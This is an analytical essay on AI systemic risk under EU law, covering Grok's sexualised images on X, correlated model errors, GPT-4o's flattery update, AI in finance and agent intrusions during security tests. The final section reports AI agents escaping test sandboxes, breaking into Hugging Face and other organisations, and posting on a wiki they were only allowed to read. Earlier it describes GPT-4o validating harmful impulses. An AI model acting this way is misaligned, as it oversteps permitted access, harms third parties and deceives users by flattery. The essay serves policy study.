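The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children. Making such an image is a serious wrong even if nobody publishes it. But if the image is not posted on X, strangers do not see it there, and it does not show other users how easily they could do the same.

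Similar tools had a smaller audience on older websites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the newspaper's estimated average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, Grok produced 43,000 images in about five hours. Videos take more work than still images, so the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat.

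X also carries sexual images made with other AI tools. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem goes well beyond Grok, and reports that X blocked research on it by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. This makes it hard to say how much non-consensual imagery would remain on X if Grok refused every such request.

After 8 January, X cut the number of images by restricting who could request them, without needing a less capable model. This suggests that access mattered at least as much as the model's capabilities. X's decisions about access and publication largely determined the scale of the abuse that the model made possible.

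### Scale and velocity

Scale is the easiest criterion to apply. X is a designated very large online platform, and millions of Grok's images appeared there. But all the published estimates are worldwide, and none shows how many victims or viewers were in Europe.

The Code does not specify whether a risk counts as high-velocity if the provider can stop it quickly but chooses not to. In this case, the number of images rose fourteenfold within days, which also suggests high velocity, but the Code's criterion compares the speed of a risk with the speed of mitigation. X could have restricted the feature on 1 January as easily as it did on 8 January. At the newspaper's rate, the extra week allowed about 1.4 million more sexualised images of women. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, by contrast, could not raise cash fast enough even once they wanted to.

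The surge in sexualised images, like the TikTok campaign in Romania, happened too quickly for a yearly risk assessment to catch. Only the assessment that the DSA requires before a platform introduces a risky new feature had a realistic chance of preventing it.

### Did the harm cascade?

Most of the harm seems to have accumulated through separate requests by different users, each of which wronged another victim. Altering one woman's photo did not cause the harm to the next woman, whereas one bank's default reduces what its creditors can pay.

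The requests may have spread by imitation. If every 100 images Grok posted led viewers to request 120 more, the number of requests would grow by a fifth with each round. If they led to only 80, the trend would die out. Posting images publicly leads to more requests because each one also shows viewers what Grok can do. In a private app, images should lead to almost no requests from other people unless users share them elsewhere.

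The surge after Musk's post fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which millions of people saw the same post and reacted independently. Economists face the same problem when they try to distinguish contagion from a common shock. X could investigate by checking whether users who had seen Grok's images were more likely to request their own. Outsiders cannot do this without X's data.

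The surge may also have caused a collective harm, which Hacker and colleagues define as one that exceeds the sum of the individual harms. If women stopped posting photos of themselves because anyone could use Grok to alter them, the surge would have affected many people who never appeared in an altered image. That would be closer to a cascade, since the abuse of some women would change the behaviour of others. This effect is plausible, but none of the three counts measured it.

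### Whether anyone can withdraw an image

X could stop new images quickly, but removing the existing ones was much harder. Engadget reported that 29 percent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, a week after the first restriction. Anyone with the direct link to an image could sometimes still view it after X had removed the post.

X could fix both failures by deleting the files from its own servers, but it cannot delete copies that users have saved or sent elsewhere. Other platforms can search for known images and block them if they cooperate. Even so, a private copy can reappear years later, and a victim has no way of knowing that the last one is gone.

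Irreversibility fits this case better than it fits most banking crises. Deleting the images from X would take ordinary effort, but retrieving every saved copy would take at least the "extraordinary effort" that the Code describes, and is probably impossible. The case also fits Recital 79 of the DSA, which refers to the difficulty of restoring the earlier situation, because removing a picture does not undo the humiliation of having had strangers see it.

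### The Commission's case against X

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X did the required assessment of Grok's features before introducing them and sent it to the Commission. The Commission also extended a 2023 investigation to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems.

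X's published assessments will not help its defence much. Vergnolle examined its three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. They discussed the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and limiting children's access to the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system. The DSA requires platforms to assess both, so on this reading X had to include Grok in the reports, though X might argue that it is a separate product. The case for including Grok is strongest for the public account, which worked inside X and posted there, and weaker for the separate app when someone uses it without ever opening X.

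The case was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission had not announced preliminary findings. Preliminary findings set out the infringements the Commission suspects, and the company can reply to them. On 3 December, the Commission reached that stage in a case against Meta over scam advertisements, more than two and a half years after opening it. At the same pace, preliminary findings against X would come in the second half of 2028.

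According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics such as AI-generated advertisements that impersonate public figures. The Commission did not have to show that an advanced model had made the advertisements. If it applies the same approach to X, the company will have difficulty defending its decision to leave Grok out of three reports.

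The EU fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, in a case that concerned matters other than Grok, including X's blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that X has challenged the fine in court with the support of the US government. The corrective measures described in *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) relate to the same case, so neither they nor the fine resolve the complaint about Grok.

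### Why the AI Act's systemic-risk rules fit poorly

xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but the AI Office could not enforce the duties behind it until August 2026, almost seven months after the surge. Nothing made public shows that it has since acted on the model behind Grok. Under the chapter, which Zacherl reproduces, signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, so xAI may have reported this one privately.

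The Code lists non-consensual intimate images as a risk to consider, but not as one of its four specified risks. xAI therefore had to consider whether the risk was systemic, but could have concluded that it was not.

The main obstacle is the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the most advanced ones can already undress people in photos. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that millions of people in the EU visit websites built for this purpose.

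xAI could therefore argue that its model added little to an existing danger. A regulator could reply that Grok was easier to use and more realistic than older tools, so it raised the level of risk. To settle this, someone would have to give older and newer models the same requests and compare the results. Even then, much of Grok's ease of use came from its place inside X, which is not a capability of the model. Another complication is that a chatbot can pass image requests to a separate image model. The duties attach to individual models, so the AI Office would first need to know which one had made the pictures and whether it was among the most advanced.

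Propagation across the value chain is also doubtful. xAI supplied its model to X, which it owned, and the images then spread horizontally among X's users rather than down into other firms' products. The requirement of a significant market impact seems easier to meet, given how many people Grok reached and the effects on fundamental rights.

Lawmakers dealt with the harm in another way, by adding a ban to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited companies from offering AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general chatbots that lack adequate safeguards (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's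 *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

The ban doesn't require proof that a model is advanced or that the risk is systemic, and it doesn't use the four criteria. A small website with a weak model can break the same rule as Grok, although authorities may struggle to find the website's owners.

### Whether anyone has to assess the combination

Hacker and colleagues call Grok "a nearly perfect example" of a risk that arises when a company builds an AI model into a large platform. They argue that neither the AI Act nor the DSA adequately addresses this risk alone. If one team tests the model and another assesses the platform, both may miss how the model and the platform make each other more dangerous.

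For example, suppose a chatbot grants one in every 100 requests for an abusive image. A model tester who expects 1,000 such requests a day would predict 10 images a day. If the feature becomes a craze on a platform, there might be 500,000 requests and 5,000 images a day, even though the model is no less safe. The platform's team might know how quickly a craze can spread but assume that the chatbot refuses abusive requests. To estimate the risk, someone has to combine the share of requests the chatbot grants with the number it is likely to receive, and consider whether publishing the images will attract more requests.

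Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a "reciprocal" analysis. The platform would examine how AI changes each of its existing risks, and the AI provider would assess its model in the setting where people will use it. Together, they would look for risks that neither the model nor the platform has on its own.

Vergnolle replies that existing platform duties already cover this case. If so, the problem is that X did not do the assessment and that the Commission has been slow to enforce the duty. She questions whether adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. The Commission evidently agrees that the DSA applies, since it opened the case under it.

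The reply is convincing for Grok on X. xAI owned X, so the group had access to the model's test results and the platform's data, and no gap in the law prevented it from combining them. Hacker and colleagues do not really dispute the duty, since they also want platforms to include AI in their DSA assessments. But their concern about Recital 118 looks justified, because the recital relies on the platform's DSA assessment and none of X's three reports had assessed Grok.

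The reply is less convincing when the model and the platform belong to different companies. A platform that buys access to another firm's chatbot has to assess the effects on its users, but it may be unable to inspect the model or fix its safeguards. The model's developer can do both, but may not know how the platform will publish the chatbot's output. Each would need information from the other before the chatbot went live on the platform.

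## One model behind many services

A fault in a general-purpose model can appear in many unconnected services at once, whereas Grok's images spread through one social network. Of the AI cases, a shared fault of this kind is the closest to finance, where banks that owe each other nothing can still fail together if they hold the same bonds.

### Two services that make the same mistakes

Suppose two banks use AI to screen loan applications, and each wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants. Someone turned down by one bank can apply to the other. If the banks' errors are independent, 0.25 percent of good applicants (0.05 × 0.05) will get a loan from neither. If both banks use the same model and make the same errors, they will reject the same 5 percent, so twenty times as many good applicants will get a loan from neither.

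Most pairs of services probably fall somewhere in between. If p is the error rate of each service and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 5 percent and ρ at 0.5, both banks reject about 2.6 percent of good applicants.

An inspector who checks the banks separately will find the same 5 percent error rate whether or not their errors are shared. Out of 10,000 good applicants, each bank wrongly rejects 500 in either case. If the errors are independent, 950 people receive one wrong rejection and 25 receive two, but if the errors are fully shared, both banks reject the same 500 people.

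Shared faults also weaken safeguards. If a hospital uses a second AI service to check the first, and each has a 5 percent error rate, the second will catch 95 percent of the first one's errors when their errors are independent, and none when they share every fault.

### How alike the errors of language models are

Firms can try to avoid shared faults by buying models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this helps by comparing the mistakes of hundreds of models. On two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones.

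| Dataset | Models | Task | Similarity of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job | Correlation of about 0.65 | 0 |

On HuggingFace, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

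Better models may therefore make fewer errors individually but more errors in common. Suppose two older models each err on 20 percent of cases, independently, so that both are wrong on 4 percent. If two newer models each err on only 5 percent of cases, but always the same ones, both are wrong on 5 percent.

The chance figures probably exaggerate how unusual the agreement is. They are calculated as if all wrong answers were equally tempting, but a well-written exam question often has one wrong answer that nearly everybody falls for. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct, and that accurate models may choose these more often. They did not compare the models with people, who might also make the same mistakes as each other. Still, the reason for the agreement makes little difference to an applicant whom every bank rejects.

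The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. If all 20 used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75 percent. When each firm picked one of the tested models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Using different models thus left out far fewer applicants than using a single model would, but far more than random ranking would. Some of the 20 percent may have been unsuitable for the job.

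In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, and applicants chose among their offers. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the best people, but the applicants who found work tended to get jobs they liked better, because the same few people received most of the offers. Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

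*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Agreement that strong may mean the answer key was wrong, and even a few such errors would inflate every measure of how often models make the same mistakes.

Newer research examines how shared errors affect groups of models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites Josef Chen's study of a "co-failure ceiling" across 67 frontier models. If every model in a group fails on the same 3 percent of cases, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 97 percent of the time. The paper also cites one titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent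 judges if the correlation between their errors is 0.44, which is lower than the correlation in the résumé test.

None of these experiments observed real services. A bank adds its own instructions, data and human checks to a model, which may make its errors less like those of other banks. The newest models in the résumé test date from 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models. The finding most likely to hold for current services is that a second supplier protects a firm better against an outage than against a mistake, because two developers' servers seldom fail in the same hour but their models may have learned the same error.

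### Flattery from GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The partial fix therefore came three to four days after the first users received the update, and the full withdrawal took about five.

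About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is more than the population of the EU. Some of these users will not have used the faulty version, and OpenAI did not publish a count of those who did or of those the version harmed.

The fault came from training. OpenAI adjusts its models with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

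Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The user trial was badly suited to detecting flattery because it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases them. OpenAI has since made behaviour problems a reason to block a release, and said it was adding tests for flattery.

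The update is a strong example of systemic risk in its scale and a fairly strong one in its velocity, because a change at one company altered the advice available to hundreds of millions of people within two days. It did not cascade in any obvious way, since one user's conversation did not cause the next user's. In financial terms, it was a common exposure. It also involved only part of what the AI Act means by the value chain, because OpenAI described the fault as one in ChatGPT, its own product, and not in other firms' services.

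OpenAI withdrew the update quickly and with ordinary effort, so the technical fault was reversible, but its effects on users may not have been. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT on Saturday whether to stop taking his medication, and the model praises his courage. On Tuesday the old version returns and would answer him more carefully, but he has no reason to ask again. A car maker that discovers faulty brakes has to stop selling the car and find the people already driving it. OpenAI took the equivalent of the first step, but its account does not mention searching stored conversations for people who had received dangerous encouragement. Such a search would have raised privacy problems.

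With so many users, even very rare harm can affect many people. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had done something serious because of the flattery, that would have been 5,000 people. The true number could be far lower, and nobody has published the evidence needed to estimate it. Hacker and colleagues argue that apologies and updates to biased models cannot undo the effects of systematically excluding or disparaging people. An assessor applying the Code's irreversibility criterion should therefore ask how long the harm to people would last, as well as how fast the provider could restore an earlier version.

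The AI Act did not require any provider to assess this risk in April 2025, because the duties began in August. Even then, it is doubtful whether the flattery would have counted as systemic. Much weaker models can also flatter people, so a provider could argue that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

### AI as a common exposure in finance

Financial authorities have started to treat AI models much as they treat an asset that many banks hold. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), examine which features of AI worsen five sources of systemic risk in finance: mismatches between what a firm could have to pay at once and what it can quickly sell, common exposures, interconnectedness, a lack of substitutes, and borrowing. The difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five.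 Concentration among a few providers worsens four, as does "model uniformity", which means many institutions using similar models.

According to the report, if many institutions rely on one model or data source, a flaw or corrupt update could make them fail at the same time. Traditional stress tests would not capture this risk well because they rely on tables of what banks owe one another. If banks shared a faulty model but had never lent to each other, every entry in their table would be zero.

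Such uniformity existed before AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and that four companies supply more than half the market for financial risk management systems. They think AI could increase the uniformity. They also report the opposing view that AI may make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do, but they say this is true only if markets are perfect.

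A shared model can also set off a sudden reaction when people discover its faults. Imagine that 30 lenders use one model to value commercial property, and a newspaper shows that it overvalues offices. All 30 may cut their valuations and stop lending against offices in the same week. Prices then fall, which hurts lenders that never used the model. The report describes the first step, in which institutions react abruptly once they recognise that a model is malfunctioning.

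The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had raised similar concerns a year earlier in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which listed dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets among the weaknesses that AI might amplify. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) followed with indicators for tracking these weaknesses. Its case study examines institutions' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers, including how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch, according to the FSB's press release (2025). Ease of switching is close to substitutability, one of the three criteria that financial authorities chose for banks in 2009.

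Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), concluded that the same AI technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when one uses it for credit scoring and another for detecting fraud, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). This seems right for outages and security flaws, which affect every use of a model. It is less obvious for errors of judgement, since a model that makes errors in assessing a balance sheet may still detect a stolen credit card. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that heavy reliance on a few suppliers increases operational risk for public authorities as well as private firms.

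Some warnings concern attacks as much as faults. At the end of August 2026, the FSB's chair addressed the risks of frontier AI in a letter to the G20 (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the chair urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

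These documents explain how a shared model could cause a crisis, but they give no example of this happening. Flash crashes show that automated trading can go wrong very fast, but Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices have usually recovered quickly and that only a few institutions suffered. The case for treating AI as a common exposure is based mostly on experiments and on reasoning from earlier crises.

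### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Some of those experiments test for herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy one another. A trader might have a private report suggesting that a share is worth buying, see five others sell, and sell as well. In this process, which economists call an information cascade, each new seller makes the evidence for selling look stronger to the next trader, although nobody has learned anything new.

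AI agents seem to herd less than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how Hansen and Lee repeated a classic study of financial professionals with language models in their place. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades appeared in up to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'. According to the paper, no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would matter most.

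We can infer little about how often AI agents make the same mistake from evidence that they herd less. Suppose 100 funds use the same model to interpret a central bank's statement, and the model misinterprets it. All 100 may sell without looking at what the others are doing. This is a common exposure, whereas herding is closer to contagion, since one trader's choice influences the next. An experiment that gives each agent its own information would not detect this problem, because the danger comes from funds getting their information from the same place.

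Using the same model does not always lead to the same decision, either. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors who had to decide whether to take their money out of a fund. As in a bank run, it could pay to leave early if others were leaving. The researchers compared two kinds of AI:

- Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, all withdrew their money, even when the fund was sound. Staying sometimes cost them everything during training, while leaving always paid a little, so they learned to leave.
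- Language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling they became unpredictable, because identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

In the middling case, economic theory also allows two outcomes, either everybody stays or everybody leaves, so the models had no firm basis for choosing. When each model received a slightly different private hint about the fund's condition, their beliefs became more alike and they began to act together. That made them more predictable, but it would be reassuring only if they all stayed.

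The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether either kind of AI is more prone to runs than people are. It does suggest that a supervisor needs to know what kind of AI investors use as well as how many use it. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six AI agents in a simulated asset market for 50 periods, also found that different language models behaved very differently. A market with a mixture of models may therefore be quite unlike one dominated by a single model, even if every model answers financial questions equally well.

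### Four levels of AI systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. The last column of the table adds what a model's developer could find out on its own.

| Level | How the risk arises | Example | What the developer can test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model and share its faults | Biased answers that distort hiring, lending and content moderation | The fault, but not how much depends on the model |
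| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Herding that makes markets more volatile | Its own model's errors, and their overlap with other models' on public tests |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok's images on X | The model's output, but not how the platform will spread it, unless the developer has the platform's data |
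| Model and institution | An institution builds a model's faults into important decisions | Predictive policing that sends officers to neighbourhoods because of past bias | The bias, but little about how officials act on it |

The levels can overlap. If several police forces used one model to predict crime, its bias would be both a single-model risk and an institutional one. The levels also don't rank risks by severity. A flaw in one ministry's benefits system could ruin thousands of families and so do more harm than a flaw in a widely used translation tool, which may only be a nuisance.

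The AI Act requires a lot of a developer that examines its own model, because at three of the levels the developer needs information about how other organisations use it. At the several-model level, public tests provide some of the evidence, but they do not show which models banks or hospitals use.

### Whether one component can be systemic

Hacker and colleagues object that a definition based only on the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on systemic risk. They write that the focus in finance is on "interaction effects rather than the properties of individual components". The example of three banks in a row supports their objection, because nobody could tell from the first bank's accounts alone whether its loss would bring down the others.

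Their own first level contains the reply that a model hundreds of applications depend on is a single point of failure, and a fault in it can disrupt all of them at once. On this view, a widely used model is a component of each application and also a link between them. Two hospitals that have never had contact are connected if the same model writes both their discharge summaries.

The reply shows that a single model can be a source of systemic risk. It gives less support to the AI Act's definition, because a model becomes a link between services through adoption, not capability. For example, a model might misread a common abbreviation in prescriptions. If one clinic uses it, the result is a local problem that a pharmacist may catch, but if 1,000 clinics use the same model, it can harm patients across a continent. The risk depends on how many clinics rely on the model and whether anyone checks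 its work. An older, weaker model built into the software of thousands of clinics could be more dangerous in this respect than a far more capable new one with few users.

Article 3(65) partly accounts for adoption, through reach and propagation across the value chain. But it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the risk from depending on a model seldom is. A day-long outage causes much the same trouble whether or not the model is among the most advanced, provided the same services depend on it. The Code's drafters included single points of failure in their list of risks to consider but later removed them from it.

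Capability matters more for other harms. If a model can help one person design a dangerous virus, the risk can be systemic even if that person is its only user. The harm still spreads through interactions, but these occur later, as infected people meet others. A developer can learn something important about this danger by testing the model in isolation, because nobody else needs to adopt it for the harm to begin. So the objection is strong for faults and outages, where the damage depends on how many services rely on the model, and weaker for misuse by a few people with a very capable model.

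### What a developer can see of its customers

To assess dependence on its model, a developer would first have to find out who depends on it. Suppose 40 banks rely on one model to screen loans. Ten buy access from the developer, and the other 30 use a software company's program that runs on the model. The developer's customer list has only the ten banks and the software company on it. The 30 banks know which company sells them the program, but perhaps not which model it uses. Neither the developer nor any of the banks can see that all 40 would make the same mistake.

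Cecchetti and colleagues describe this problem in finance, where an institution may be exposed through the "clients of clients of clients" of a supplier. They think regulators probably do not see all of these connections, and add that even developers may lack an accurate overview of how their own systems behave.

Knowing how much a model is used is a poor substitute for knowing what it is used for. A developer can count the requests that a medical software company sends, but a million requests to draft appointment letters may matter less than a thousand to calculate doses. The developer also cannot tell from the traffic whether a doctor checks each answer or whether a customer has a second supplier. Even a second supplier may offer less protection than it appears to if its service runs on the same model.

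Developers could use contracts to require business customers to report critical uses, name the products they build on the model and test what happens when it is unavailable. Some customers would object to revealing their plans to a company that might compete with them, and many people use a model without a negotiated contract. The developer would still see only its own part of the market. It could not know whether its customers also relied on another supplier's model that was trained on similar data and made similar errors.

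Financial supervisors can require banks to answer their questions, but the main AI developers are outside their authority, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out. The FSB found market correlations and dependence on suppliers "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are limited and suppliers are not transparent, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, as Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reported, but these are for senior managers of financial institutions, not model developers.

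The EU has a partial solution for banks. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support critical functions. Supervisors could combine these registers to find many of the 40 banks in the example, if the software company had disclosed which model it used. Hospitals, schools and courts have no similar register for AI models. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, but it cannot obtain a list of dependent services that the developer has never compiled.

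Shared errors are easier to study than shared dependence. Public leaderboards already record many models' answers to the same questions, and Kim and colleagues urge their operators to track how closely the models' errors match. A developer could make this comparison for its own model without asking its customers for information.

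## Cyber intrusions by AI agents and the release of model weights

A fault in a model does widespread damage only if many services depend on that model, but a model that can break into computers may do such damage even if it has no customers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had reached the internet during security tests and entered other organisations' systems.

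### What the companies disclosed

The larger intrusion was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, without all the safeguards it uses for the public. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the open internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks got online and looked for answers in other organisations' systems. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and by the next day had far-reaching access to several groups of its servers.

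Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that the agents also used accounts on four other online services.

Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days and went public on 16 July, without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. It had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

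OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The test machines had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that there was none. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three cases by 24 July. By 30 July it had managed to reach two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions.

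The companies responded mostly with conventional security measures. Hugging Face closed the security flaw, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had found, and delayed some training. Anthropic was still helping two of the organisations clean up when it published its account.

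A third case emerged in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents that were only allowed to read a German wiki had posted about 18,000 messages on it, apparently to collect tips for their tasks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* (2026).

### The Commission's questions

The European Commission first used its new powers under the AI Act in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

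In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Stanciuc reported that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations were expected that month or in January. They would have to deal with an objection that lawyers had already raised.

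### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably covers the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones.

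The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, objects that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. OpenAI says Sol had a lesser role, in which its agents repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Sol's involvement may be enough to bring part of the incident under the Act.

Apollo Research thinks the exemption can be read as ending once a developer deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Neither point helps much if the developer only tested the model.

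The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. This definition fits a planned trial much better than an accident.

The exemption therefore seems likely to apply to OpenAI's research model but unlikely to apply to Sol. For each of Anthropic's models, it depends on whether the model was on the EU market when it was tested. Signatories to the Code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. According to Euractiv, OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. It may have done so out of caution or because it accepted that it had a duty to report.

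### Scale without users

The intrusions were small when measured by the number of systems breached. One model in Anthropic's tests scanned about 9,000 targets but broke into only one company. Scale is hard to judge because the number of users, which is very important for platforms, was irrelevant here. The research model had no customers but did more damage than most models with millions of customers.

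The incident could have been much larger in scale. Hugging Face is part of the value chain because many developers get their models there. If the agents had altered popular models, the changes could have reached the firms that build on them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and confirms that the company's own published software was clean.

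A signatory doesn't have to decide whether this meets the requirement of propagation at scale, because cyber offence and loss of control are both specified risks in the Code. The requirement would matter more for a dangerous capability the drafters had not thought of.

### Hours for the agents, days for the report

Under Measure 9.3, which Zacherl reproduces, the time a signatory has to report an incident depends on the harm:

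- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the second category of incident, since Hugging Face could repair its servers and there is no sign that critical infrastructure stopped working. The table shows how the five-day deadline would apply if the Act covers these incidents.

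| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | 11 July | April, for the earliest |
| Developer knows its model did it | 20 July | 24 July |
| Five-day deadline | 25 July | 29 July |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

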